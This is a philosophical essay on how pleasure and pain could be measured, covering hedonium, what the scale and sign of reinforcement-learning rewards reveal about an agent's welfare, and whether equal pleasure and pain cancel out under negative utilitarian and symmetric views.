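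We may care too much about whether a being is human. If our descendants slowly evolved into another species, most people would still care about them, so being human can't be what matters. We may also care too much about variety. Five seconds on a beach and five at a waterfall sound better than ten seconds on the beach, even if we suppose that every moment is equally good. But perhaps that is only because we imagine the extra pleasure of a change of scenery, which is already counted in how good each moment is.

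The advocate then compares an ordinary, fairly happy middle-class life with an equally long life spent staring at a blank wall in the greatest possible bliss. The advocate says that we will prefer the second life if we avoid both mistakes.

The point about variety is fair, and Benthamites make the same point about having dessert last. But it works only for someone who already accepts that variety is valuable only for the pleasure it gives. Kraut's concertgoer wants the sound of the orchestra as well as the pleasure, and wanting both does not involve a counting error.

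The advocate also tries to prove that the value of an outcome is the sum of the value of its moments. The advocate claims that all the relevant facts about an outcome are facts about conscious experiences, so a combination of experiences could have extra value only if there were a further fact outside the experiences, which is impossible. This doesn't follow, because the value of a set of experiences could depend on how they fit together, as Velleman thinks it does in a marriage. Similarly, once we know every note in a melody and when it comes, there are no further facts about the melody, but its quality isn't the sum of the quality of its notes.

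The advocate's numbers also can't be meaningfully added up, because they only rank moments. The advocate assigns them so that you would always rather relive the moment with the higher number.

Other writers object to hedonium without mentioning integers. One of them points out that utilitarians often describe the ideal future as one with a vast number of happy lives, but the most efficient way to make pleasure may not involve lives. It might be to simulate the moment when someone's girlfriend agrees to marry him and repeat it forever, without simulating the relationship, or to simulate a particularly excitable butterfly drinking nectar.

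Even if the best design turned out to involve people, each of them might live alone. In a simulation in which everyone interacts, 1,000 people form 499,500 pairs, and each person's mind has to keep track of the others. Simulating 1,000 people on separate desert islands might take much less computation. If they were nearly as happy as they would have been together, the computation saved could be used to simulate enough additional people to make total happiness higher.

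A hedonist could reply that pleasure may require something like a human life, in which case the butterflies would feel nothing. The objector thinks this is irrelevant. Suppose someone believes that a country's output is what fundamentally matters, but admits she wouldn't want to increase it if doing so didn't make people better off. Then she cares about people's welfare, even if output and welfare always rise together in practice. Likewise, someone who would reject the butterflies even if they did feel pleasure doesn't think pleasure is all that matters.

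This objection seems stronger than the large-integer argument, because in it the butterflies are conscious and their pleasure is real, which is all that hedonists ask for. Hedonists can still accept the conclusion, as the advocate of hedonium does. They could instead say that pleasure counts only when it is part of a life, but then they would have to explain what the life adds besides more pleasure.

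Some defenders of engineered happiness would say that both the wirehead and the butterfly are unfair examples. *Wirehead Hedonism* argues that people have a badly mistaken idea of the options because the standard picture of artificial bliss is a rat that compulsively presses a lever to stimulate its own brain. We don't find rats appealing, so we recoil. If the most pleasant minds could also be alert and interested in things, much of the opposition to them might disappear. But a hedonist who wants to maximize pleasure can choose such minds only if they are also the most efficient way to produce it.

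### A small mind with a large number

The large-integer argument refutes the claim that a number in memory is enough for hedonic value. Nobody can tell how much pleasure a program feels just by adding up the rewards it stores, because the same bits could stand for a different number or for none. The argument doesn't refute the view that only pleasure matters or that pleasure has real amounts, because a hedonist can hold both views and say that only experiences are pleasant.

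But this doesn't get rid of the large numbers. Yudkowsky and Babel both proposed more than a bare integer. Yudkowsky imagined a brain with a digital pleasure centre, and Babel imagined a program that might be able to feel. Suppose that the simplest mind capable of pleasure takes up a terabyte, and that one kilobyte of it registers how intense the pleasure is. This mind is conscious, so it satisfies the advocates of hedonium. We can satisfy Armstrong by giving it a world to explore and make predictions about. Its number measures a real feeling, so the thermometer objection doesn't apply. We still need to know what happens when somebody changes the number from 10 to 10^2466.

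Changing the integer may not change the feeling unless the mind also behaves differently. Alternatively, more intense pleasure may need more hardware. If each unit of pleasure took one atom, the observable universe could hold about 10^80 units, far fewer than a kilobyte can represent. A hedonist who rejects both possibilities would have to say that editing one kilobyte of this mind could do more good than all the pleasure anyone has ever felt.

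## What the size and sign of a reward number can show

What the edit does depends on how the rest of the mind uses the number. By trial and error, a reinforcement-learning program learns a *policy*, a rule for what to do in each situation, that brings in the largest total reward. It gets a reward after each step, and later rewards usually count for less. With a *discount factor* of 0.9, for example, a reward loses a tenth of its weight for every step it lies in the future. If *g* is the discount factor and *r*₀, *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the rewards, the value of a policy is

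*V* = *r*₀ + *g r*₁ + *g*² *r*₂ + …

If the rewards depend on chance, the value is the average of this sum.

### Different numbers, same choices

Suppose an engineer replaces every reward *r* with *ar* + *b*, where *a* is positive. The value of each policy becomes

*aV* + *b*(1 + *g* + *g*² + …) = *aV* + *b*/(1 − *g*).

The last term is the same for every policy, and multiplying by a positive number keeps the policies in the same order, so the best policy doesn't change. If *g* is 0.9 and the engineer adds 10 to each reward, every policy gains 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. Policies worth 30 and 42 are now worth 130 and 142. If she multiplies each reward by a million instead, they are worth 30 million and 42 million.

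Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, derives a similar result for a program that runs for a fixed number of steps, *T*, without discounting. Adding *c* to every reward adds *Tc* to every total, so the ranking of the totals stays the same. As far as choices are concerned, the unit and zero of reward numbers are therefore arbitrary, like those of decision utilities.

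Both results assume that every policy collects the same number of rewards. Adding 10 to every score reversed the ranking of a concert and two walks because the walks had two scores and the concert had only one.

The results also don't cover how quickly a program finds the best policy. Suppose two levers pay 1 and 2. A program starts by estimating both at 0 and always pulls the lever with the higher estimate. If it pulls the worse lever first, that estimate rises above 0, and the program never tries the other one. If we subtract 3 from both rewards, the levers pay −2 and −1. After the first pull, the worse lever's estimate falls below 0, so the program tries the better lever and soon settles on it.

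*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) uses shifts like this on purpose, and in a toy example a shift speeds up the discovery of a good policy. In the lever example, the shift matters only because the starting estimates stayed at 0. If we had lowered them by 3 too, the program would have got stuck on the worse lever as before.

### Multiplying every reward by a million

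*Valence* is how pleasant or unpleasant a state is. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) uses "functional valence" for a state that plays the role of pleasure or displeasure in a system, whether or not the system is conscious. On a functional view of pleasure, how good a conscious state feels depends entirely on this role. Multiplying all of a program's rewards by a million changes none of its choices, so on this view, doing so adds no pleasure. Tomasik's reply to Babel relied on the same idea.

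For some learning methods, the engineer also has to divide the learning rate by a million. The learning rate determines how far the program adjusts itself after each reward, and without this correction the adjustments would be a million times too large. The need for this correction doesn't make the size of a reward a measure of pleasure, because a large reward with a small learning rate can produce the same adjustment as a small reward with a large learning rate.

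Someone who rejects the functional view could say that the amount of pleasure depends on something physical, such as how many neurons fire. In a brain, stronger signals may need more firing, so nobody could multiply them all without changing anything else. But a computer that stores rewards as 64-bit numbers uses the same amount of memory for a reward of 1 as for a reward of a million.

Changing a single reward is different from multiplying all of them. Suppose a mind gets 10 for hearing a song, 8 for a walk and 0 for sitting still, and somebody changes the 10 to 10^2466. The mind will now give up a lifetime of walks for a tiny chance of hearing the song. That is a large change in how the mind works, so someone who holds the functional view can't dismiss it.

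But we could describe the edited mind equally well by leaving the song at 10 and lowering the walk to 8 × 10^−2465, since this divides every reward by 10^2465. In the first description, the song has become unimaginably blissful, while in the second it is as good as before and the walk has become almost worthless. The mind makes the same choices either way, so we can't tell from them which description is right. They show only how much the song matters to the mind compared with the walk, but a hedonist wants to know how pleasant each one is.

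Tomasik estimates how much today's reinforcement-learning programs matter by comparing them with insects. He guesses that a fruit fly, with its 100,000 neurons, might matter thousands of times as much as a simple program for each learning update, though he admits that he made up the factor of thousands. A computer can run thousands of updates in the time a fly takes for one, so the programs on a graduate student's laptop might matter about as much as one insect. The estimate doesn't depend on the size of the programs' rewards, so multiplying the rewards wouldn't change it.

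### Balancing a pole

The sign of a reward raises the same problem. In CartPole, a standard practice task, a program pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. In *Key questions about artificial sentience*, Robert Long, a philosopher who studies whether AI systems could have feelings, describes two ways to reward the program. It can get 0 while the pole is up and a negative reward when the pole falls, or a positive reward while the pole is up and 0 when it falls. Long says the two programs would learn and behave identically. It would be strange if one suffered and the other enjoyed itself.

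Tomasik takes the point from the computer scientist Lenhart Schubert, who imagined a robot that yells for help when it is injured. The robot would still yell if we shifted its rewards until they were all positive, so it seems that "the pain would not have been banished after all".

CartPole is an imperfect example because a run ends when the pole falls, so policies can differ in how many rewards they collect. But Long's two schemes still rank policies identically if there is no time limit and the program discounts later rewards. Suppose *g* is 0.9 and the pole falls after *n* balanced steps. The first scheme, with a penalty of 1, gives a value of −0.9^*n*. The second, with a reward of 1 per balanced step, gives 10 − 10 × 0.9^*n*, which is 10 more than ten times the first value.

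A third scheme subtracts 2 from every reward in the second one:

| Reward per balanced step | Reward for the fall | Value if the pole falls after 2 steps | Value if it falls after 10 steps | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −0.81 | −0.35 | Keep the pole up |
| 1 | 0 | 1.90 | 6.51 | Keep the pole up |
| −1 | −2 | −3.52 | −7.21 | Let the pole fall |

Under the third scheme, balancing the pole forever is worth −10, while dropping it immediately is worth −2.

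Even Long's two schemes can rank policies differently if there is a time limit and no discounting. Suppose a run lasts at most 100 steps. One policy always drops the pole after 99 steps, while another has an equal chance of dropping it immediately and of keeping it up until the end. On average, they score −1 and −0.5 under the first scheme, which favors the risky policy, and 99 and 50 under the second, which favors the reliable one. This difference doesn't support the idea that a minus sign means suffering, since a program that takes more risks isn't obviously in more pain.

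### When a program can end the episode

*DERAIL* (2020), a set of tests for learning algorithms, includes a pair of tasks that isolate the effect of letting a program end an episode (one run of a task) early. The program can move back and forth between two places until time runs out, or go to a third place, which ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other. If there are ten steps, staying until the end earns 10 in the first task and −10 in the second, while leaving on the first step earns 1 or −1. The best plan is to stay until the end in the first task and leave immediately in the second, although the tasks differ only in that every reward is 2 higher in the first.

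*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these tendencies survival bias and termination bias. A program that gets positive rewards on the way to a goal may put off reaching it, and a program that gets negative rewards while its task is to stay upright may fall over as soon as it can.

Shifting rewards changes nothing when the shift covers every step, but this one left out the time after the exit, which the program treats as worth 0 per step. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes a way to make those steps explicit. Instead of stopping, the episode continues forever in a final state where each step has a reward of 0. Adding 2 to every reward, including these, changes each step before the exit from −1 to +1 and each step after it from 0 to 2, so leaving immediately is still the best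 plan.

So the program's behaviour depends on how the rewards compare with the number assigned to being finished, which somebody has to choose. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) questions the standard practice, which is to choose 0 on the grounds that nothing is known about what comes afterwards. If all the other rewards are positive, we might expect the value after the end to be positive too, which would make 0 too low. By the same reasoning, 0 would be too high if they were all negative.

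### Ending life as the test

We could still use the exit to define a zero, by calling a program's life good if the program would act to prolong it and bad if it would act to end it. This resembles the duration method, which finds the hedonic zero by comparing some time in a feeling with none. The minus sign would then have a meaning, because a shift in the rewards that makes a program go straight to the exit changes more than the notation.

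Tomasik considers this proposal but rejects it, because pain and pleasure would still feel different to him if he knew exactly when he was going to die, and because a simple program has no concept of death. He also notes that the result depends on the program's initial value for death. The program can't correct this value by experience, because it learns nothing after dying. With a reward of −1 at every step and a discount factor of 0.9, staying alive forever is worth −10. The program will therefore choose death if its initial value for death is 0 and avoid it if that value is −50, even though the rewards during life are the same in both cases.

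A program without an exit has no value for being finished. Someone would have to add that value before we could tell what the program would do if it had an exit, and the answer would depend on the value they chose. A defender could still raise that question in reply to the point about fixed lifetimes, but the program's existing rewards don't settle it.

The test also measures the program's whole expected future rather than its present state. A program that gets −5 today will stay if it expects 100 tomorrow. To find the sign of a single moment, we would have to let the program skip that moment and keep the rest of its future the same. We would then need to assign a number to the skipped time, which raises the same problem.

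### Better than expected

Daswani and Leike looked for a measure of a program's happiness that doesn't change when somebody rewrites its rewards. They wanted the measure to meet four conditions:

- **Scaling:** rewriting every reward *r* as *cr* + *d*, with *c* positive, makes no difference.
- **Subjectivity:** happiness depends only on information available to the program.
- **Commensurability:** we can compare the happiness of different programs.
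- **Agreement:** the measure fits what we know about human happiness.

They define happiness at each step as

reward + *g* × (new estimate of future reward) − (old estimate of future reward).

Suppose a program estimates its future reward at 50. It then gets a reward of 3 and raises its estimate to 60. With *g* at 0.9, its happiness is 3 + 54 − 50 = 7. If we add 10 to every reward and the program learns to expect this, both estimates rise by 100. Its happiness is then 13 + 144 − 150, which is still 7.

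This gives happiness a zero that doesn't move when we shift the rewards. It also suggests that adding a number of any size to every reward, even the enormous one Babel proposed, would raise the program's happiness only temporarily. Adding 10, for example, makes its happiness 13 + 54 − 50 = 17 at first, but the extra happiness disappears as the program adjusts its estimates.

Multiplying the rewards by a million still multiplies the happiness by a million. Only the sign stays the same however the rewards are scaled, so the scaling condition is met only in part. Daswani and Leike also admit that we can't use their numbers to say which of two programs is happier. One program can estimate how happy it would be in the other's position by applying its own estimates to what happened to the other, but each might then conclude that the other is happier.

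The definition fits some ordinary cases. Daswani and Leike imagine Mary, who gets a free drink on a flight just before hearing that the engines have failed. The drink is better than she expected, but the news lowers her estimate of the future much more, so she is unhappy overall. If she had already been sure the plane would crash, the news would hardly have changed her estimate, and the drink would have made her happy.

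It might also explain why people's happiness often returns to roughly its old level after they win the lottery or have a serious accident. A program with a perfect model of its world has an average happiness of zero, because its rewards equal, on average, the rewards it predicts. Daswani and Leike concede that this doesn't explain why some people are consistently happier than others.

The evidence from people is inconclusive, as the researchers acknowledge. They used data from a smartphone experiment in which 18,420 people chose between sure rewards and gambles and regularly reported how happy they were. Their formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the reports, and adding up the rewards did about as well, at 0.59. The two formulas gave similar predictions because the average expected reward was close to zero.

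The main difficulty is pain that somebody fully expects. If a patient's back hurts every day exactly as much as she predicted, her happiness is zero on this definition, but her back still hurts. Daswani and Leike avoid saying that she feels nothing bad by distinguishing happiness from pleasure, which they identify with the reward itself. But then their definition gives a zero only for happiness, and Sidgwick's hedonic zero was supposed to mark the zero of pleasure. Tomasik makes a related point about the brain: once an animal has learned that a signal predicts food, its dopamine rises at the signal, yet we know from our own experience that most of the pleasure comes from eating.

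The definition also makes happiness depend on what a program compares its results with. Some programs estimate how well the best policy would do, even though they make occasional random moves to explore. On average they do worse than their estimates, so they count as unhappy. Other programs include the random moves in their estimates, and on average they come out at zero. Two such programs could make the same moves and get the same rewards, so the zero comes from the program's standard of comparison. This has some plausibility, since people who measure each day against the best day they could have had are often disappointed too.

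### The cost of strong feelings

Long mentions another possible source of a zero, an idea of Yew-Kwang Ng's that the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris developed. Animals could in principle get all the right incentives from pleasure alone, with a little of it for starving and a lot for eating. Ng argues that they also suffer because strong feelings of either kind use energy, and animals save energy by feeling roughly neutral most of the time and having strong feelings only about unusually good or bad events.

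Shlegeris illustrates this with a robot that brings home 10, 11 or 13 pieces of rubbish, each equally often. Its owner rewards it with chocolates and punishes it with lumps of coal. Both cost $1 each, and the robot dislikes a lump of coal exactly as much as it likes a chocolate. Giving one chocolate per piece costs $34 over three typical days. Giving chocolates only for pieces beyond the tenth provides the same incentives for $4. The cheapest scheme gives a lump of coal for 10 pieces, nothing for 11 and two chocolates for 13, at a total cost of $3.

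The owner minimises the cost by placing the zero at the median, the middle result in order of size. The rewards are then −1, 0 and 2, which average about 0.33, so on this account the robot's life is slightly good overall. A robot that brought home 10, 12 or 13 pieces would get −2, 0 and 1, so its life would be slightly bad.

These results depend heavily on how the cost rises with the strength of the signal. If a signal twice as strong costs four times as much, for example, the cheapest zero is the mean, and every such robot has a neutral life on average. For the robot that collects 10, 11 or 13 pieces, the results are:

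| Cost of a signal of size *s* | Cheapest zero | Rewards | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* | 11 | −1, 0, 2 | 0.33 |
| *s*² | 11.33 | −1.33, −0.33, 1.67 | 0 |
| *s*⁴ | 11.49 | −1.49, −0.49, 1.51 | −0.16 |

The robot does the same work and has the same incentives in each row, but its life is good in the first, neutral in the second and bad in the third. To use this method to decide whether a wild animal's life is worth living, we would need to know exactly how much of the animal's resources its feelings use, and to assume that evolution had found the arrangement that uses the least.

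The account is an appealing explanation of why animals feel both pleasure and pain, but it doesn't explain what makes a state neutral, because it starts with a signal that already has a zero. The owner can save money by giving nothing for 11 pieces only because giving nothing is neither a reward nor a punishment. The account also explains little about CartPole, since a computer usually needs no more resources to store and process a reward of 1,000 than a reward of 0.

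### Seeking and avoiding

Tomasik prefers to distinguish pleasure from pain by what they make an agent do. A bad experience is one the agent tries to end and to have less often in future. Injury has to be bad in this sense, because if repairing an injury felt good and the injury didn't feel bad, the agent would hurt itself to enjoy the repairs.

Butlin's 2026 talk, *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, gives a more detailed version. He suggests that a pleasant or unpleasant experience picks out something, such as an action or a stimulus, and motivates a response that implies an evaluation of it. For example, someone who enjoys what she is doing carries on, and someone who touches a bruise stops touching it. Turning left at a junction out of habit doesn't count, because it doesn't imply an evaluation of the junction.

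Adding 10 to every reward doesn't change what a program approaches or avoids, so this test avoids the problem with using the minus sign. But approaching one thing often means avoiding another. Suppose a program moves from a room where it gets 5 per step to one where it gets 8. We could say it is seeking the second room or avoiding the first, and it would do the same if the rewards were −8 and −5. Tomasik raises this problem by asking whether the CartPole program is seeking a balanced pole or avoiding a fall.

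A fixed cutoff would help give the sign meaning. *[Valence series] 1. Introduction* describes a brain signal with a cutoff at zero. When the signal is positive, the current thought stays and can lead to action. When it is negative, the brain drops the thought and searches, partly at random, for a new one. Adding 10 to the signal would make the brain keep many thoughts it would otherwise have dropped, unless we also moved the cutoff to 10. The numeral 0 is therefore arbitrary, but the division between thoughts the brain keeps and thoughts it drops doesn't depend on which numbers we choose.

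It is less clear that the cutoff marks the hedonic zero. Tomasik observes that vomiting can be the best response to food poisoning and still be unpleasant. That unpleasantness is needed to put you off spoiled food. The thought of going to the bathroom may stay in your mind because the alternatives are worse, even if you feel awful the whole time.

Butlin also gives a reason to think that the reward number often doesn't show whether a system feels good or bad. In a common form of training, a neural network processes an input and produces an action before the training procedure uses the reward to adjust the network. The reward therefore can't affect how the network processed that input. If an experience would have to arise during that processing, the network can't feel the reward as good or bad, whatever its sign.

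This argument doesn't apply to every program. Some networks receive their earlier rewards as part of the input. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, has a network that evaluates positions it might reach, and these evaluations influence its next move even when it is no longer learning. Butlin treats such evaluations as better candidates for valenced states than the reward in the training code, though he doesn't claim they are conscious.

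Other researchers look for such states directly in a network's internal activity. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going?*, compared the activity of language models after rewards and punishments, and found that the two correspond to roughly opposite directions. Subtracting the average activity after punishments from the average after rewards, and then doing the reverse, gives opposite results by arithmetic alone. A reader of the paper noted that a third group of cases, in which the path ended, keeps the result from being trivial, but asked how to interpret the result once that group is mixed in. *The Pain Axis* (2026) looks for a representation of pain specifically, as distinct from bad experience in general.

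Directions like these may show that a model distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones, but they don't show where zero is. Each direction is a difference between averages, so adding the same amount to the activity in every case leaves the direction unchanged, just as *β* cancelled out of every difference in utility. They don't provide a unit either, because doubling the length of an arrow doesn't change its direction. To find a zero, we would have to find the point along the direction where the model's behaviour changes, for instance from continuing a task to abandoning it.

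### Separate channels for pleasure and pain

Brains might have a kind of zero that most programs lack. A program can store −5 as easily as 5, but a neuron can't fire fewer than zero times a second. Dopamine neurons fire at a low rate even when nothing happens, so they can signal a worse-than-expected outcome by firing less, but their rate can't fall far. Tomasik describes a model by the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw and colleagues in which a second chemical, serotonin, signals outcomes that are much worse than expected. The overall signal is dopamine's minus serotonin's.

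Suppose a program similarly sends rewards above 0 to one channel and rewards below 0 to another. Rewards of −3, −1 and 2 then use both channels. If we add 5 to each, they become 2, 4 and 7, and all three go to the first channel. If the channels learn differently, the program's behaviour may change, even in an episode of fixed length. Moving the dividing line to 5 would restore the old behaviour, so here too the program's design, rather than the number 0, sets the zero point.

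*On the duality of pain and pleasure processing* (2025) gives a reason to build agents with separate systems for pleasure and pain. In simulated grid worlds that changed over time, these agents did better than agents with a single scale. One system passed on the highest values and the other the lowest, so an agent could raise some estimates and lower others without interference.

This is the most promising proposal because it fits what we know about brains and gives zero a role in how the agent learns. But the simulations test how well agents perform, so they don't show that an inactive channel feels neutral. The two channels can also have different units, and subtracting one from the other then requires a conversion rate. And a single reward number can't distinguish a state in which neither channel is active from one in which both are strongly active and balance exactly.

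## Whether equal amounts of pleasure and pain cancel out

Someone who eats chocolate while pinching herself is in a different state from someone who feels nothing. But if the pleasure and the pain are equal, a hedonist who adds up feelings gives both states a value of zero. On that view, she has no reason to prefer having both feelings to having neither.

Whether equal amounts of pleasure and pain cancel out depends on what "equal" means. Woodard, in *The Value and Significance of Ill-Being*, imagines a world with one inhabitant, Smith, whose level of pain or pleasure might be −10, −1, 1 or 10. Is it as good for Smith to go from −10 to −1 as to go from 1 to 10? If the numbers measure how good his life is for him, the answer is trivially yes, because both are gains of 9. The question is worth asking only if the numbers measure the feelings themselves and nobody used the value of the feelings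 to choose the numbers.

### Four ways to match a bath with a cold wind

Suppose Ann can spend half an hour in a warm bath and half an hour standing in a cold wind. We want to find a wind that is as unpleasant as the bath is pleasant.

Bentham's acceptance test asks whether Ann would prefer to have both a bath and a cold wind, would prefer to have neither, or doesn't care. We lower the temperature of the wind until she doesn't care, which happens at 6 °C. The pleasure of the bath and the pain of the wind are then, by definition, equal and cancel out. If she had refused the pair, we would have concluded that the wind was too cold and warmed it up, so nothing Ann does could show that an equal pleasure and pain fail to cancel.

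**Noticeable steps.** In Edgeworth's unit, the bath is 12 just noticeable steps above the hedonic zero and a 3 °C wind is 12 steps below it. The pleasure and pain are therefore equal by this measure, whatever Ann thinks of the pair. She would in fact refuse the pair, because for her the bath only just makes up for a wind at 6 °C. If she would want three such baths to make up for the 3 °C wind, a step of pain counts three times as much for her as a step of pleasure.

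The two experiences last equally long, so they are equal if their intensities match. We can't find the match by trading intensity against duration, because that method itself uses the acceptance test to compare pleasures with pains. But Woodard mentions that some psychologists think people can match the strength of different kinds of sensation, such as the loudness of a sound and the sweetness of a taste. Ann could adjust a tone until it was as loud as the bath was pleasant, then find a wind that was as unpleasant as the tone was loud. If she settled on a wind of 4 °C, she would refuse this pair too.

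**Energy use.** If Ann were a computer simulation, we could call the two feelings equal when they took the same amount of energy to produce. Suppose the bath and an 8 °C wind took the same amount. Since 8 °C is milder than 6 °C, she would gladly take both the bath and the wind.

| Definition of "equal" | Wind that equals the bath | What Ann prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | 6 °C | No preference |
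| Noticeable steps | 3 °C | Neither |
| Matched intensity and duration | 4 °C | Neither |
| Physical cost | 8 °C | Both |

Ann's feelings and preferences are the same in every row, but pain counts for more than pleasure under two of the definitions and for less under another. Under the acceptance test, the question of which counts for more can't arise.

Woodard tried a similar comparison on himself, between half an hour in a warm bath and half an hour of being cold. He couldn't tell whether adding both would make his life better or worse, and he suspected that he was judging how large each feeling was by how much it seemed to matter. Griffin (1979) suggested in *Is unhappiness morally more important than happiness?* that this is common. In a passage that Knutsson quotes, Griffin says that judging a happiness and an unhappiness to be equal may be no different from being indifferent to having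 both. If so, someone who tries to match intensities may be applying the acceptance test without realising it.

The philosopher Thomas Hurka takes this worry seriously in *Asymmetries in Value* (2010), but thinks we can sometimes compare the intensities of a pleasure and a pain without comparing their values. Mathison reports two of his reasons in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being* (2018). The first is that the pain of torture seems obviously more intense than the pleasure of eating a jelly bean. The second is that intense pleasures and pains both take up a lot of our attention, so we could call a pleasure and a pain equally intense if they distract us equally from everything else.

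The jelly bean example shows that we can make some comparisons, but such lopsided ones don't establish which pleasures and pains are equal. The attention test could do that, but it may be biased. Pain's function is to interrupt us, so it might take up more attention than a pleasure of the same intensity. We would then overestimate the pain's intensity and, if pain counts for more than equally intense pleasure, mistake that extra weight for greater intensity.

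### Agents that can't tell both from neither

Some agents are indifferent because of how they are built. If a program's whole state is one signed number, that number is 0 both when events worth +5 and −5 happen together and when neither happens, so the program can't prefer one case to the other.

Even this program isn't always indifferent when one event follows the other. With a discount factor of 0.9, getting +5 and then −5 is worth 5 − 4.5 = 0.5, while the reverse order is worth −0.5. An engineer could also make the program multiply every negative event by 3 before adding, so that the pair came to −10. The program's choices would then fit two descriptions equally well, that it gives pain extra weight or that the bad event was worth −15 all along.

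If a program adds the reward numbers for a piece of chocolate and a pinch and gets 0, that doesn't show that the pleasure and pain cancel out for a creature that feels them. The signs of reward numbers are partly a matter of convention, so a stored 0 needn't mean that anything feels neutral. A person given the chocolate and the pinch also feels both, and can ask whether the chocolate is worth the pinch, a comparison the program can't make once it has added the two numbers and discarded them.

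Shriver, in *The Asymmetrical Contributions of Pleasure and Pain To Animal Welfare*, argues from neuroscience that pleasure and pain are two different types of experience rather than two ends of one scale. That would contradict Moen's dimensionalism and make cancelling less natural, since we don't expect a sound to cancel a smell. But pleasure and pain could still cancel out, because a person can be indifferent between getting two very different things, such as a pay rise and a longer commute, and getting neither.

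### How a weight of 3 disappears

*Weak negative utilitarianism* is the view that happiness and suffering both matter but suffering matters more, by some finite amount. Suppose its defender says that pain counts three times as much as pleasure. If *P* is the amount of pleasure in an outcome and *N* the amount of pain, the value is

*P* − 3*N*.

If pain counts triple, the value of an outcome is *P* − 3*N*, and a concert at 20 and a toothache at 5 come to 20 − 15 = 5. If we instead measure pain in a unit one third as large, the toothache is 15, the value is *P* − *N*, and the total is still 5. The same conversion works for every outcome, so the two formulas always agree about which outcome is better. "Pain counts triple" and "pains are three times as large as you thought" are therefore the same view in different units.

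This method also works for more complicated weights. If the badness of a pain were the square of its intensity, we could use that square as our measure of intensity, and badness would then be proportional to the measure.

In *What is the difference between weak negative and non-negative ethical views?*, Knutsson (2016) describes a disagreement about the intensity of joy and misery, which nobody can measure independently. A traditional utilitarian might say that the misery of a depressed person about to commit suicide is as large as the joy of a researcher who makes the discovery she has worked towards all her life. Someone with a more negative view replies that the joy is nowhere near as large, and that only a heroin rush, or perhaps a happiness no human has ever felt, would match that misery. Both can accept the formula *P* − *N* and still disagree about how large *P* and *N* are, and Knutsson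 thinks this is at least partly a disagreement about values.

Knutsson points out that this problem affects people who weigh pleasure and pain equally just as much as people who give pain extra weight, even though only the second group has an additional number to explain. We need to know what a unit of happiness and a unit of suffering are before we can say either that a unit of suffering matters three times as much or that the two matter equally.

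The disagreement becomes real once something other than value fixes the unit of pleasure and pain. If Ann and her critic both count noticeable steps and both give pleasure and pain equal weight, they must agree about the 3 °C wind.

### The case for symmetry

Most people would say that the worst pains they can imagine are far worse than the best pleasures are good. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, thinks evolution can explain this without assuming any deep difference between pain and pleasure. An animal that dies of an injury loses all its future chances to reproduce, while a single act of sex adds only a little to its reproductive success. We should therefore expect the pain of a deadly injury to be more intense than the pleasure of an orgasm, but we can't infer from this how intense pleasure could be in a mind that evolution hadn't shaped.

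Shulman therefore compares hedonium with *dolorium*, matter arranged to produce as much pain as possible. If hedonium produces *H* units of pleasure per joule and dolorium produces *D* units of pain, he assumes by default that *H* = *D*. Both feelings need to affect memory and decisions and be open to conscious reflection, and he sees no reason why either should need more hardware for this. If a future civilisation spends five times as much energy on hedonium as on dolorium, the balance is 5 − 1 = 4 in favour of pleasure. If pain had three times the weight of pleasure, the balance would be 5 − 3 = 2, and if it had ten times the weight, 5 − 10 = −5.

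A commenter objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so we might expect painful mental states to be more common and easier to produce. Doctors and torturers can cause terrible pain by stimulating a nerve, while intense pleasure is hard to induce. Shulman replied that these are facts about evolved bodies. Damage often happens in one place, where a simple nerve can detect it, but an animal's successes are harder to recognise. Someone designing a mind from scratch wouldn't have to copy this arrangement.

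This is a good reason not to treat human agony and human ecstasy as the limits of what is possible. Knutsson (2017), in his reply to Shulman, accepts that there could be beings who feel more pleasure and more pain than we can. But the equation *H* = *D* assumes that a unit of pleasure and a unit of pain are the same size. If we define the units by energy, *H* equals *D* by definition, and we still have to ask whether a joule's worth of each would cancel out. If we define them by what agents would choose, the equation could be false, but we have never met the agents whose choices would test it. Shulman suggests using both kinds of evidence and expects them to agree, but he acknowledges that some people will care more about dolorium even if *H* = *D*.

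Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* questions the assumption that pleasure has a peak as far from zero as the worst pain. Some followers of Epicurus held that the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure. If we mostly seek relief from needs and cravings, there may be no pleasure beyond perfect contentment to compare with agony. This view seems hard to reconcile with the fact that comfortable people feel even better when they hear wonderful news. But it shows that Shulman's claim of symmetry is about what pleasure is, as well as about energy.

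The philosopher Toby Ord argues for symmetry in a different way, by trying to show that there is no good way to state the alternative. Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, says that happiness and suffering have no obvious natural unit, so a weak negative utilitarian has to borrow one. He can think of two candidates:

- **Moral value.** If a unit of each is whatever makes the world better or worse by a given amount, a unit of suffering can't count for more than a unit of happiness.
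- **Contribution to a person's wellbeing.** If a unit of each is whatever makes her life better or worse for her by a given amount, extra moral weight on suffering makes sense, but it can condemn changes that benefit everybody.

To illustrate the second, Ord supposes that everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness, a gain of 5 each. But if suffering has ten times the moral weight of happiness, each trade changes the value of the world by 10 − 50 = −40, so it would be wrong to allow it. The same problem arises with smaller weights. If the weight is 1.5, people who accept 5 units of suffering for 6 of happiness gain 1 each, but each trade makes the world worse by 1.5. Ord thinks it is absurd to say that you act immorally by staying to the end of a film when you are hungry, if you are right that the ending is worth the hunger.

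Woodard calls this a powerful objection. It shows that the extra weight conflicts with the *Pareto principle*, which says that an outcome can't be worse than another if it is better for some people and worse for nobody. Other moral views conflict with this principle and still have defenders, including some that value equality or liberty for its own sake. But their defenders can argue that the change destroys something besides welfare, whereas here only people's welfare changes, and it goes up.

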